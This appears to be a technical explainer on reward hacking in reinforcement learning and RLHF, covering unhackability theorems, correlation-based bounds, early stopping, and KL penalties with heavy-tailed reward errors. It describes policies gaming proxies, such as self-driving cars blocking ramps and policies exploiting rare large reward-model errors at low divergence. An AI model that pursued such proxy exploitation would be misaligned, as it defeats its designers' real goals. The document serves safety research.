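
In one of the paper's examples, a robot cleans some of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room adds 1 to G. If M counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises M from 0 to 1 and lowers G from 2 to 1, so M is hackable. If M counts the attic and the bedroom, no switch between sets of rooms raises M and lowers G, so M is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen.

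The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, because it then has more policies to choose from. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, which gives M = 0.9 and G = 1.9. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises M to 1 but lowers G to 1.

### Why expected return is linear in visit counts

Skalse and colleagues use Markov decision processes. An agent moves among a finite number of situations, and each action earns a reward and affects which situation comes next. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

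To find a policy's expected return, we would normally add up the discounted rewards step by step. But every time the agent takes action a in situation s, the expected reward is the same number, R(s, a). We can therefore collect these terms and write

expected return = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of situation and action. F(s, a) is the visit count, which adds up γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t.

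Suppose a teacher faces the same situation in every lesson and γ is 0.9. The visit counts add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. A teacher who drills the class on past papers in a quarter of lessons has a visit count of 2.5 for drilling and 7.5 for teaching the syllabus. If G is 0.2 for a drilling lesson and 1 for a syllabus lesson, the expected true return is 0.5 + 7.5 = 8.

The return is linear in the visit counts, though usually not in the action probabilities, so a policy with visit counts halfway between those of two others has a return halfway between theirs. Someone in a long hallway who tosses a coin once to choose a direction and keeps walking that way will end up far from the start, while someone who tosses a coin before every step will mostly stay near it.

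Because return is linear in visit counts, we can draw each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as an arrow pointing in the direction in which its return rises fastest. Policies with equal returns lie on a flat surface at right angles to the arrow. Moving the point by one unit changes the return by the length of the arrow times the cosine of the angle between the step and the arrow.

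### Two rewards ten degrees apart

Suppose the possible visit counts lie in a plane, and the arrows for G and M each have length 1 and are 10 degrees apart. M seems like a very good proxy for G, because a unit step along M's arrow raises M by 1 and G by cos 10°, or 0.985.

A unit step at 95 degrees to G's arrow and 85 degrees to M's raises the proxy M by cos 85° ≈ 0.087 and lowers the goal G by the same amount, because cos 95° ≈ −0.087.

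Every step between 90 and 100 degrees from G's arrow, on M's side, raises M but lowers G. These directions cover 10 of the 180 degrees in which M rises, so a random step that raises M has a 1 in 18 chance of lowering G. If the arrows are θ degrees apart, the chance is θ/180, and this holds in any number of dimensions if all directions are equally likely. The chance is zero only when the arrows point the same way.

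A small angle doesn't limit how much G can fall for each unit gained in M. A step at 99.9 degrees from G's arrow lowers G by about 98 for each unit it adds to M. As the step's angle approaches 100 degrees, this ratio grows without limit.

### The proof

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy along with every policy close enough to it. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on such a set, they rank its policies identically.

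1. In an open set, every policy gives each action some positive probability. We can then recover the policy from its visit counts, by dividing the count for each action by the total for that situation. Small changes in the policy and small changes in the visit counts therefore correspond one to one, and a result from topology shows that a small step in any possible direction of visit counts leads to another available policy.
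2. Draw each reward's arrow within the space of possible visit counts. Neither arrow has zero length, because neither reward is trivial. Scale both to length 1, call them u for M and v for G, and let θ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction u − v changes M in proportion to 1 − cos θ and G in proportion to cos θ − 1. If θ isn't zero, M rises and G falls, so M is hackable.
3. If M is unhackable, θ must therefore be zero. By linearity, M(π) equals a positive number times G(π) plus a constant for every available policy, including those outside the open set. The two rewards rank all of them in the same order.

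In the plane, u − v points at 95 degrees to G's arrow. Skalse and colleagues' version of the second step compares the flat surfaces of equal return through a policy. If these surfaces differ, some nearby policy reveals a disagreement.

The set of all policies contains an open set, so the theorem applies to it. (According to the paper's abstract, one of the two rewards must then be constant, but this omits the case where the two rewards rank policies identically.) The theorem still applies if a designer considers only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. The policies whose return is within some margin of the best contain an open set, however small the margin, and so do the policies that choose one action with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent in every situation.

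Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes required all attributes to compete for resources. The theorem in this section makes no assumption about how actions affect later situations, but its conclusion is weaker. It implies that some change raises M and lowers G, and doesn't determine where optimization ends.

### Finite sets of policies

If the designer allows only a finite number of policies, there may be no policy close enough to reveal the disagreement. The robot that cleans fixed sets of rooms has eight policies, and M can safely leave out the kitchen.

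Skalse and colleagues argue that a proxy like this exists for any true reward on a finite set of policies. They start with M equal to G and gradually rotate its arrow until it points the opposite way. At some angle, M gives equal returns to two policies that G ranks differently. At the first such angle, M hasn't reversed the order of any pair, so it is unhackable, but it no longer ranks every pair as G does.

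The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. If they do, each reward either ranks the policies from one end of the line to the other, ranks them in reverse, or gives them all the same return. The first tie during the rotation is then a tie between all policies, which makes M trivial. This always happens with only two policies, since any two points lie on a line. If the visit counts aren't collinear, the rotation can avoid trivial rewards and the original proof works.

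The theorem guarantees little when the set of policies is large. It shows only that M can create a tie somewhere, and a tiny rotation may be enough to do that when there are a huge number of closely spaced policies. The resulting proxy could be almost as hard to specify as G.

### Simplifying a reward

Designers often hope that a proxy can be a simpler version of the goal. Skalse and colleagues define a simplification as a proxy that turns some strict preferences into ties but never reverses a preference or breaks an existing tie. Every simplification is unhackable, but some unhackable proxies are not simplifications. In the example where M ignores the kitchen, M is not a simplification of G, because G values the attic and the kitchen equally while M gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the kitchen.

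Counting clean rooms is a simplification if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. Any two rooms together are worth at least 2.5, which is more than any single room, so a robot that cleans more rooms always does more good. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two, so the count is hackable. It is safe to ignore the differences between rooms only if they are small enough compared with the value of a whole room.

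Whether a non-trivial simplification exists depends on how many ties G already has. Suppose the policies' visit counts differ in D independent directions, and the differences between policies that G ranks equally span d of these. The simplification has to keep those ties, which leaves D − d directions for its arrow. The arrow needs at least two directions, because with only one it must point the same way as G's arrow or the opposite way. The way Skalse and colleagues count dimensions does not exclude the two-policy exception. They conclude that a reward can always be simplified if it gives every policy a different return, but with two policies the only possible tie makes the reward trivial.

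New ties can also force other ties. If the robot's designer decides that the attic doesn't matter once the other rooms are clean, the reward for cleaning the attic must be zero. Cleaning it then adds nothing to the proxy reward, even when the rest of the house is dirty.

### Errors in a world model

An agent can also have the right reward function but mispredict the results of its actions. A world model is a learned or hand-built simulator that predicts which situation follows each action. Let M be a policy's return in the simulator and G its return in reality, under the same reward function. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the world model exploitable if some change of policy raises M and lowers G.

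The geometric proof no longer works, because the same policy has different visit counts in the simulator and in reality. The paper instead compares how the two returns respond to small changes in action probabilities. If their directions of steepest increase differ anywhere in an open set of policies, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. If the directions agree throughout the open set, they agree for all policies that give every action a positive probability, because each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The simulator and reality then rank all policies identically. So on any set of policies that contains an open set, a non-trivial world model is exploitable unless it ranks policies exactly as reality does.

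The guarantee for finite sets of policies doesn't carry over to world models. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start in either of two situations, each with one right action that earns 1 and one wrong action that earns 0. One policy is always right, another is always wrong, and a third is right in only one of the situations. Whatever a world model predicts about the next situation, it ranks the always-right policy first and the always-wrong policy last. Since every world model gives the same ranking, none is exploitable here, but there is also no safe world model with a different ranking. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee one.

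It does give a guarantee if small reversals are acceptable. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probability for any set of next situations is off by at most δ. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead matter. The simulator and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε each if

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)·δ) ≤ ε.

With δ = 0.01 and h = 11, the left-hand side is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, so the largest possible reversal is 1 point out of 11. With h = 100, the largest possible reversal is nearly 50 points out of 100. The paper gives an example that reaches this limit, so a simulator with errors of 1 per cent can be badly wrong about which of two long-term plans is better.

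### A harmful change exists, but will anything find it?

Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to every pair of available policies, regardless of the optimizer, so no choice of learning algorithm can make a hackable proxy unhackable. For the same reason, the theorem can't be used to determine whether a particular algorithm will ever make a harmful change. In the ten-degree example, an optimizer that moves straight along M's arrow also raises G, at least until it reaches the edge of the available policies.

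The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with low M and high G counts against the proxy even if no optimizer would find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. Solving climate change would be a better outcome that earns less dishwashing reward, but the robot is very unlikely to learn how to do that and then give it up for cleaner plates. Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple policies with low M and high G. An optimizer might find one early in training, which would lead the designer to trust the proxy. Further training could then raise M while lowering G.

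They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring small reversals or weighting each pair of policies by how likely it is to come up during optimization. They also conclude that rewards learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable and so can't be optimized safely. The theorem supports the claim about hackability, but the claim about safety needs further evidence because, as they acknowledge, hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

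A designer usually needs a good final policy rather than a correct ranking of all policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) notes that correcting a few of a proxy's rewards may be enough to make its best policy optimal for the true goal.

### Comparing the result with a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost no realistic proxy could pass Skalse and colleagues' test. They also want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from unreasonable ones such as −G. Maximizing −G makes G worse, but nobody would choose it as a proxy.

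They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under familiar behaviour. Their definition of a proxy therefore requires M's rewards to have a positive correlation, ρ, with G's rewards across the situations a base policy visits and the actions it takes there. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes M has a lower true return than the base policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. G penalizes total commuting time, and M is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the researchers optimized M, the self-driving cars blocked the ramps onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

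A proxy can fail Skalse and colleagues' test and pass this one. In the ten-degree example, suppose the designer allows only policies within a fixed distance of the base policy in the plane. The policy that maximizes M lies at the edge, in the direction of M's arrow, and achieves 98.5 per cent of the largest possible gain in G. The proxy is unhackable under this definition because the harmful sideways steps don't count. But the definition covers only exact maximization, so a limited optimizer could still lower G with a proxy that passes.

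### A lower bound on the true return

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound that covers policies short of the maximum. It limits how far the new policy's visit counts can move from those of the base policy. Rescale both sets of visit counts to add up to 1, and write p for the new policy's share of visits to a pair of situation and action, and b for the base policy's share. The chi-squared divergence is

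χ² = Σ p²/b − 1.

The χ² divergence therefore heavily penalises a policy for doing something 50 times as often as the base policy. If a policy spends all its time on something that takes up 2 per cent of the base policy's visits, χ² is 1/0.02 − 1 = 49. The KL divergence is only log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, because it depends on the logarithm of the factor of 50.

Let x be the rise in the average proxy reward per step compared with the base policy, and y the rise in the average true reward. Measure each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The theorem states that

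y ≥ (x − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ.

The proof starts by writing the standardized proxy reward as ρ times the standardized true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ². So x is at most ρ·y + √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

If the right-hand side is positive, G must have improved. A designer can therefore maximize x − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) instead of M. This prevents reward hacking whenever the resulting value is positive, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't guarantee that any policy achieves a positive value.

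Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same information. They consider every true reward that has a correlation of ρ with the proxy, find the one that would be worst for a given policy, and choose the policy that does best in this worst case. Their bound is

y ≥ ρ·x − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − x²).

This bound is never weaker than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, because it accounts for how raising M uses up part of the divergence and leaves less for movements that harm G. As long as x is positive, the two bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, so the newer one doesn't show that any more policies are improvements. But it guarantees a larger gain for those policies, and the policy with the largest guaranteed gain can be different.

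For example, suppose a teacher's base policy is to show films in 49 per cent of lessons, teach the syllabus in 49 per cent and hand out leaked exam questions in 2 per cent. G gives 1 for a syllabus lesson and 0 for the others. M, the gain in marks, is 0 for films, 1 for the syllabus and 2 for leaked questions. The correlation under the base policy is 0.86. Direct calculation gives

| Policy | Syllabus | Leaked questions | M | G |
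|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 49% | 2% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Maximizes M | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 0 |
| Maximizes Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | 88% | 12% | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Maximizes Liu and colleagues' bound | 92% | 8% | 1.08 | 0.92 |

Both bounds stop the teacher from relying on leaked questions, but the teacher still uses them more often than before. The policy selected using Laidlaw and colleagues' bound has a guaranteed gain in G of 0.30 and an actual gain of 0.39. The policy selected using Liu and colleagues' bound has a guaranteed gain of 0.43, which equals its actual gain.

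The designer has to know ρ, which means measuring G on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. If the designer in this example believes that ρ is 0.97 when it is 0.86, both methods choose leaked questions in every lesson, and G falls to 0. Liu and colleagues say that there is currently no principled way to choose the best ρ. They tried several values in each test environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a simulator of insulin treatment.

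In the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues report a median true return (in thousands) of −2.28 for the base policy, −57.38 after optimizing M alone, and −1.15 after optimizing M with the chi-squared penalty on visit counts. Training on G directly gave −0.93. The researchers used G to choose the penalty's strength, so these results show what the penalty can achieve when its strength is chosen well. A designer who can't measure G couldn't choose the strength this way.

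They also tested penalties on changes in action probabilities, the kind developers commonly use for language models. In the insulin simulator, training with these penalties didn't improve on the base policy, but training with the penalty on visit counts did. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action probabilities, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general lower bound like theirs. For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

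Neither bound gives a guarantee if the new policy does something the base policy never does, because χ² is then infinite. In theory, this should keep an optimizer away from unfamiliar behaviour. But in a large environment nobody can compute χ² exactly, so each group trained a neural network to estimate it. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still sometimes did things the base policy never did, because the network had been trained too little to detect them. Training the network for longer reduced this behaviour considerably.

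## Where a policy turns harmful on the way to the proxy's optimum

Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that for almost every proxy, some change of policy raises M and lowers G, but not that an optimizer will ever make that change. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains how an optimizer that at first improves G can come to make such a change on its way to the highest M.

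### The shape of the available policies

We again draw policies as points in the space of visit counts and rewards as arrows. The possible points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and straight edges, such as a cube. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given situation. With S situations and A actions, the polytope has S·(A − 1) dimensions and at most A^S corners. Visit counts can't fall below zero, so a policy that never takes some action in some situation lies on a face.

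For example, suppose each of a teacher's lessons is equally likely to be in the morning or the afternoon. In the morning the teacher either teaches the syllabus or shows a film, and in the afternoon either drills the class on past papers or teaches music. Let x be the share of morning lessons spent on the syllabus and y the share of afternoon lessons spent on drilling. The policies then form a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose the returns are

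M = 2x + y and G = 2x − y,

so drilling raises marks but is worth less than music. M's arrow is (2, 1), G's arrow is (2, −1), and the angle between them is 53.1 degrees.

### How the climb turns a corner

Karwowski and colleagues model the optimizer as steepest ascent, which always moves in the available direction that raises M fastest. Starting from a teacher who chooses at random, it goes through these points:

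| Stage | Policy (x, y) | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the face x = 1 | (1, 0.75) | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Reaches the highest M | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |

At first the optimizer moves straight along M's arrow. G rises because this direction is less than 90 degrees from G's arrow. At (1, 0.75), the teacher has stopped showing films, so x can't increase further. The optimizer can still raise M by increasing y, so it moves up the face. This new direction, (0, 1), is 116.6 degrees from G's arrow, so G falls.

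G can fall after the first turn only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between M's arrow and the face's normal, the line at right angles to the face. In the example, these angles are 53.1 and 26.6 degrees. This condition is not sufficient. If the true return were 0.4x + 2.2y, its arrow would also be 53.1 degrees from M's, but on the other side of M's arrow, and the true return would keep rising along the face.

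In higher dimensions the optimizer may hit many faces, and G may start to fall at each turn. Karwowski and colleagues prove that M's gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. If it increased, a straight line from the start of one segment to the end of the next would gain M faster than the first segment. The polytope of visit counts is convex, so it contains that line, and steepest ascent would have taken it. Because the path never turns back towards M's arrow, they expect G to be more likely to fall as optimization continues.

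### The angle as a measure of misspecification

Karwowski and colleagues measure how wrong a proxy is by the angle between the two arrows. They first project both arrows onto the polytope's own dimensions, which removes any part of a reward that can't affect how policies compare, such as a bonus that every action earns.

A small change in the angle can have a large effect on the outcome. With the proxy 2x + 0.1y, which is 29.4 degrees from G, steepest ascent still ends at (1, 1), where G is 1. With 2x − 0.1y, which is 23.7 degrees from G, it ends at (1, 0), where G reaches its maximum of 2. The endpoint switches at 26.6 degrees, where the proxy's coefficient on y is zero.

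### The stopping rule

Suppose a designer knows M and knows that G's arrow is within θ degrees of M's, where θ is at most 90. Let |M| be the length of M's arrow, and let d be the distance between the visit counts of two policies, A and B. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some possible G ranks B below A if and only if

(M(B) − M(A)) / d < |M| · sin θ.

To see why, let α be the angle between M's arrow and the step from A to B. The left-hand side is |M| · cos α. The arrow of the least favourable G lies on the far side of M's arrow from the step, at an angle of α + θ to the step. The step lowers this G if α + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is equivalent to cos α < sin θ.

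The designer compares each policy with the next one and stops before the first step that satisfies the inequality. The paper's pseudocode mistakenly reverses the inequality. In the example, |M| is √5 and sin θ is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79. M gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the first segment but only 1 on the second, so the designer stops at (1, 0.75), where G is highest on this path.

The rule guarantees that no step lowers G, whichever possible reward is the true one. If M's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, every later step would lower some possible G, so continuing would be unsafe without more information. On other paths, the rule may stop earlier than necessary. The guarantee still holds on those paths, and also when θ is larger than the real angle.

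The guarantee doesn't hold if θ, the designer's upper bound on the angle, is too small. A designer who believed that the angle in the example was at most 20 degrees would use a threshold of 0.76 and continue to (1, 1). Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the result can be as bad as optimizing M without any safeguard.

### What stopping early gives up

If the true return is 0.4x + 2.2y, stopping at (1, 0.75) gives 2.05, but continuing to (1, 1) would have given 2.6. The designer can't distinguish this case from the original one by looking at M. A quarter of the directions within 53.1 degrees of M's arrow would make the last segment harmful, and the rest would make it beneficial. The rule stops anyway because it protects against the worst case.

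Karwowski and colleagues also bound how far the final policy can fall short of the best G. If both arrows have length 1, the shortfall is at most the polytope's greatest width minus the product of cos θ and the distance from the start. Their proof assumes that G has gained at least cos θ per unit of that distance, which is certain only before the first turn. At (1, 0.75), the bound is 1.08 and the actual shortfall is 0.34, so the bound is loose even in this simple case.

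In another version of the algorithm, whenever the next step might be harmful, the designer gets better information about G instead of stopping for good, then continues with an improved proxy and a smaller θ. If the information keeps improving until θ shrinks to zero, this process ends at the best policy for G. The teacher's employer would need to learn only whether drilling is better than music, and could wait to learn this until the films have stopped.

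Neth's chill optimization needs no bound on the angle, but the designer must be able to tell when G falls.

### How often the true return fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested their account in four families of small simulated environments:

- square grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, with end points in two opposite corners;
- grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where an agent that moves next to the edge may slip off;
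- environments of 2 to 512 situations with random transitions between them;
- branching trees up to nine levels deep.

In each environment they drew two random rewards, used one as G, and made ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions.

They varied optimization pressure in two ways. One method finds the policy that maximizes M plus a bonus for acting randomly. The other computes the best proxy return that can follow each action, then makes actions with higher returns exponentially more likely. In both, a parameter controls how random the policy is, and less randomness means more pressure. To measure the damage, they rescaled G so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, then subtracted G at the highest pressure from the highest G at any pressure.

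G rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 results. This share counts drops of any size and depends on how the rewards were sampled, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. In a further set of random environments, larger angles correlated with larger drops (0.29). The number of situations had no clear effect.

Early stopping prevented the drop in every case, but it often lost a large share of the true return. The table shows the share lost, averaged over the two ways of varying pressure. The second row covers grids with a path along which movement carries no penalty.

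| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 43% |
| Grid with a free path | 41% | 37% |
| Other grids | 30% | 21% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |

Even when there was a drop to avoid, stopping early could lose more reward than it saved. Among those results, the paper's fitted line reaches zero loss only at a drop of about 0.21, a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. The line fits loosely, but it suggests that the rule rarely produces a net gain when drops are small. In a blog post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers recommend the rule for situations where avoiding a drop matters much more than good performance.

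### Optimizers that take another route

The polytope, the arrows and the angle between them are the same for every optimizer. The test for whether a step could lower G is also the same, since it applies to any two policies. But how G rises and falls depends on the path the optimizer takes.

An exact maximizer could jump straight from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1). M gains 1.5 over a distance of 0.71, or 2.12 per unit, which is above the threshold of 1.79, so the jump passes the test. G rises from 0.5 to 1, but the designer never sees the policy at (1, 0.75), where G is 1.25. The designer also misses that policy if an optimizer follows the steepest path and the designer checks only the two ends.

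The result of a jump also depends on where it starts. Suppose the teacher spends 90 per cent of mornings on the syllabus and only 10 per cent of afternoons on drilling, which gives a G of 1.7. Jumping to (1, 1) raises M by only 1.21 per unit of distance, so the jump fails the test. It would also lower G to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues also have a method that doesn't depend on a path. It considers every true reward whose arrow is the same length as M's and within θ of it, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. If we measure returns as gains over the random policy, this method also chooses (1, 0.75) in the example. Any optimizer that reaches a local maximum of this objective in the space of visit counts has found a policy with the highest possible worst-case return.

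Most training methods adjust a network's parameters instead of changing visit counts directly. Karwowski and colleagues expect these methods to follow roughly the steepest path anyway, but a commenter under the blog post doubts that reinforcement learning on language models does. If the commenter is right, the turn at a face may not explain why those models' true performance falls. The test for a harmful step would still be valid, but designers would have to estimate the visit counts, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results in a large environment.

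### Where the bound on the angle comes from

Another commenter objects that the rule assumes away the central problem. In typical cases of Goodhart's law, the proxy is reasonable under familiar conditions and completely wrong outside them. For example, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Assuming a small bound on the angle rules out such failures.

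In the earlier example of leaked exam questions, M correlates well with G under the base policy, which rarely hands out the questions. But the angle gives every action equal weight, however rare, and here it is exactly 90 degrees. At that angle, the stopping rule allows only steps straight along M's arrow, which replace films with leaked questions and leave G unchanged.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the data used to learn the proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Either estimate could miss the leaked questions if it used only typical lessons. A bound on the angle also covers behaviour that the base policy never shows, unlike the guarantees of Laidlaw and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. The designer therefore needs evidence about that behaviour to justify the bound.

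### Early stopping in later work

Later work on early stopping for language models mostly does not use the angle. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop. With Llama2-7B, GPT-4 judged the results better than those from training with a standard reward model and a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) uses scores from a separate evaluation. In a representative run, those scores peaked about 55 per cent of the way through training, while the reward model's score kept rising. Both methods depend on a signal that tracks G, so they resemble Neth's rule more than the theorem.

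*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also treats reward hacking as movement in the wrong direction. Its method projects each training update back onto a trusted direction instead of stopping training. The projection happens in the model's parameter space, where returns are not generally linear, so the proof about angles between rewards doesn't apply.

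Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a designer should optimize a proxy learned from n pairwise comparisons of answers. In their model, the largest possible gain in G grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln n and the KL budget in nats. They therefore recommend increasing the budget in proportion to ln n, so doubling the budget requires squaring the number of comparisons. Counting comparisons is much easier than bounding an angle, but the model assumes that the true values of different answers are independent Gaussian draws.

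## Optimizing under a limit: best-of-N sampling and KL penalties

Developers who can't measure how far a reward model is from the true goal often limit how far optimization can move a language model from its base policy. In best-of-N sampling, the limit is the number of answers, N. In training, it is usually a KL penalty, so the developers maximize

average M − β · (KL divergence from the base policy),

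where a larger β keeps the model closer to its base policy. They often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. They hope that the reward model is accurate on the kind of answers the base policy gives, so that a policy that stays close can't go far wrong.

A tight enough KL limit does prevent large losses. If G always lies between 0 and R, Pinsker's inequality implies that average G can't change by more than R·√(KL/2), with KL in nats. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses this to limit how much G can gain, but it limits losses equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, a policy 0.02 nats from the base policy can lose or gain at most 0.1, however bad the proxy is. From 2 nats upwards the inequality allows any change, and developers often want to go further than that.

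### What best-of-N costs

To find the KL divergence of best-of-N, replace each answer's score with its rank v, the share of the base policy's answers that score lower. Under the base policy, v is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N draws has density N·v^(N−1), so

KL = ∫ N·v^(N−1) · ln(N·v^(N−1)) dv = ln N − (N−1)/N.

For N = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats (8.5 bits). Each doubling of N adds about 0.7 nats.

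The formula is exact if M has a continuous distribution under the base policy, so that no two draws tie. A language model has a finite number of possible answers, so the formula gives only an upper limit on its divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives tighter limits from the probability of each answer. If an answer has a base probability of p, best-of-N can make it at most (1 − (1−p)^N)/p times as likely. For example, if a model gives each of two answers half the time, best-of-1,000 almost always returns the better one. That answer's probability has only about doubled, so the divergence is about ln 2, or 0.7 nats. The formula is close to exact when every answer has a probability far below 1/N and ties are rare.

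Best-of-N uses its KL divergence efficiently when errors are Gaussian. The table compares three optimizers, each with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the base policy. G is standard Gaussian and independent of the error ξ. The error is either standard Gaussian or follows the power law P(ξ > t) = t⁻² for t above 1.

| Optimizer | Average M, Gaussian error | Average M, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
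| Keeps the top 1 in 368 | 4.4 | 38 |
| Best of 1,000 | 4.6 | 56 |
| Highest M that 5.9 nats allow | 4.9 | no limit |

With Gaussian errors, G is half of M for each of the three optimizers, so they also achieve similar values of G. With the power-law error, a policy at the same distance can have an arbitrarily high average M.

### A small divergence and an enormous reward

Kwa and colleagues prove that if M has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the base policy, then for any target and any KL budget above zero, some policy stays within the budget and has an average M above the target.

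We can see how with an error whose tail is P(ξ > t) = t^(−α). Call this probability q. Build a new policy that gives answers with errors above t with probability ε, and other answers the rest of the time, keeping the proportions within each group as they were. Every answer in a group changes in probability by the same factor, so

KL = ε · ln(ε/q) + (1−ε) · ln((1−ε)/(1−q)).

If ε is larger than q, the second term is negative. The first term is less than ε · ln(1/q), because ln ε is negative, and ln(1/q) is α · ln t. So if we choose

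ε = δ / (α · ln t),

the divergence stays below δ. The answers with huge errors now add at least ε·t to the average error, which is δt/(α · ln t). This grows without limit, because t grows much faster than its logarithm.

For example, let α = 2, t = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.1. Then ε = 0.1/27.6, or 0.0036, so about one answer in 276 has an error above a million. Average M is at least about 3,600, and the exact divergence is 0.076 nats. If t is a billion and δ stays the same, average M is at least 2.4 million.

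If G is independent of the error, the answers with huge errors have the same average G as the rest, so average G stays unchanged. Kwa and colleagues show that even without independence, if G has a light tail, a small divergence can't raise its average far above the base policy's. For a standard Gaussian G, the average can rise by at most √(2·KL), which is 0.39 when the divergence is 0.076 nats.

The trick fails if the error's tail is exponential. With P(ξ > t) = e^(−t), ln(1/q) is t instead of α · ln t. Moving probability ε onto errors above t therefore raises the KL divergence by about ε·t nats and average M by about ε·t, so a larger t doesn't help. With 0.1 nats, a policy can raise the average error from 1 to at most 1.52. Kwa and colleagues prove that if M has a light tail, any fixed limit on KL divergence also limits average M.

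They also give a result in favour of KL penalties. If G and ξ are independent, both have light tails and G has no upper bound, average G under the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor proportional to exp(M/β). When G and ξ are standard Gaussian, average G is 1/β and the KL divergence from the base policy is 1/β² nats.

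But this result seems to need tails lighter than exponential. If the error is exponential with mean 1 and G is standard Gaussian, an optimal policy exists only for β above 1, because at lower values the factor exp(M/β) grows faster than the tail shrinks. The average G under the optimal policy is still 1/β, so it stays below 1.

The theorem about heavy tails carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished answer, and a model can produce any distribution over answers by choosing suitable probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word). This is possible because adding a given token to an answer always has the same result. In an environment with random events, an agent may have no policy that produces the required distribution.

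### Whether training would find such a policy

Kwa and colleagues describe their low-divergence policies as one family among many that achieve a high M. The policy that training finds depends on the training dynamics. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think M and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which might allow G to rise as well.

They expect worse results when developers cap the divergence, and argue for this informally. Suppose a model can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large those errors are. Once the errors are large, exploiting them slightly less often loses a lot of M, while a drop in quality loses very little. A model at its KL cap therefore does best by giving up quality. In the power-law example, using 0.1 nats of divergence on a standard Gaussian G would raise it by at most 0.45, whereas using the same amount on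 errors adds thousands to M.

Another risky design applies a bounded function, such as one that levels off at 1, to average M before subtracting the KL penalty. A policy can then get nearly all of the available reward from rare, enormous errors while its KL divergence from the base policy stays close to zero. As a result, every nearly optimal policy has about the same G as the base policy.

Developers can prevent this failure by using a reward that is bounded or light-tailed, but this can create another error if the true goal is heavy-tailed. For example, the reward for a program that trades shares should reflect very large profits and losses. If developers clip the reward to a narrow range, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward.

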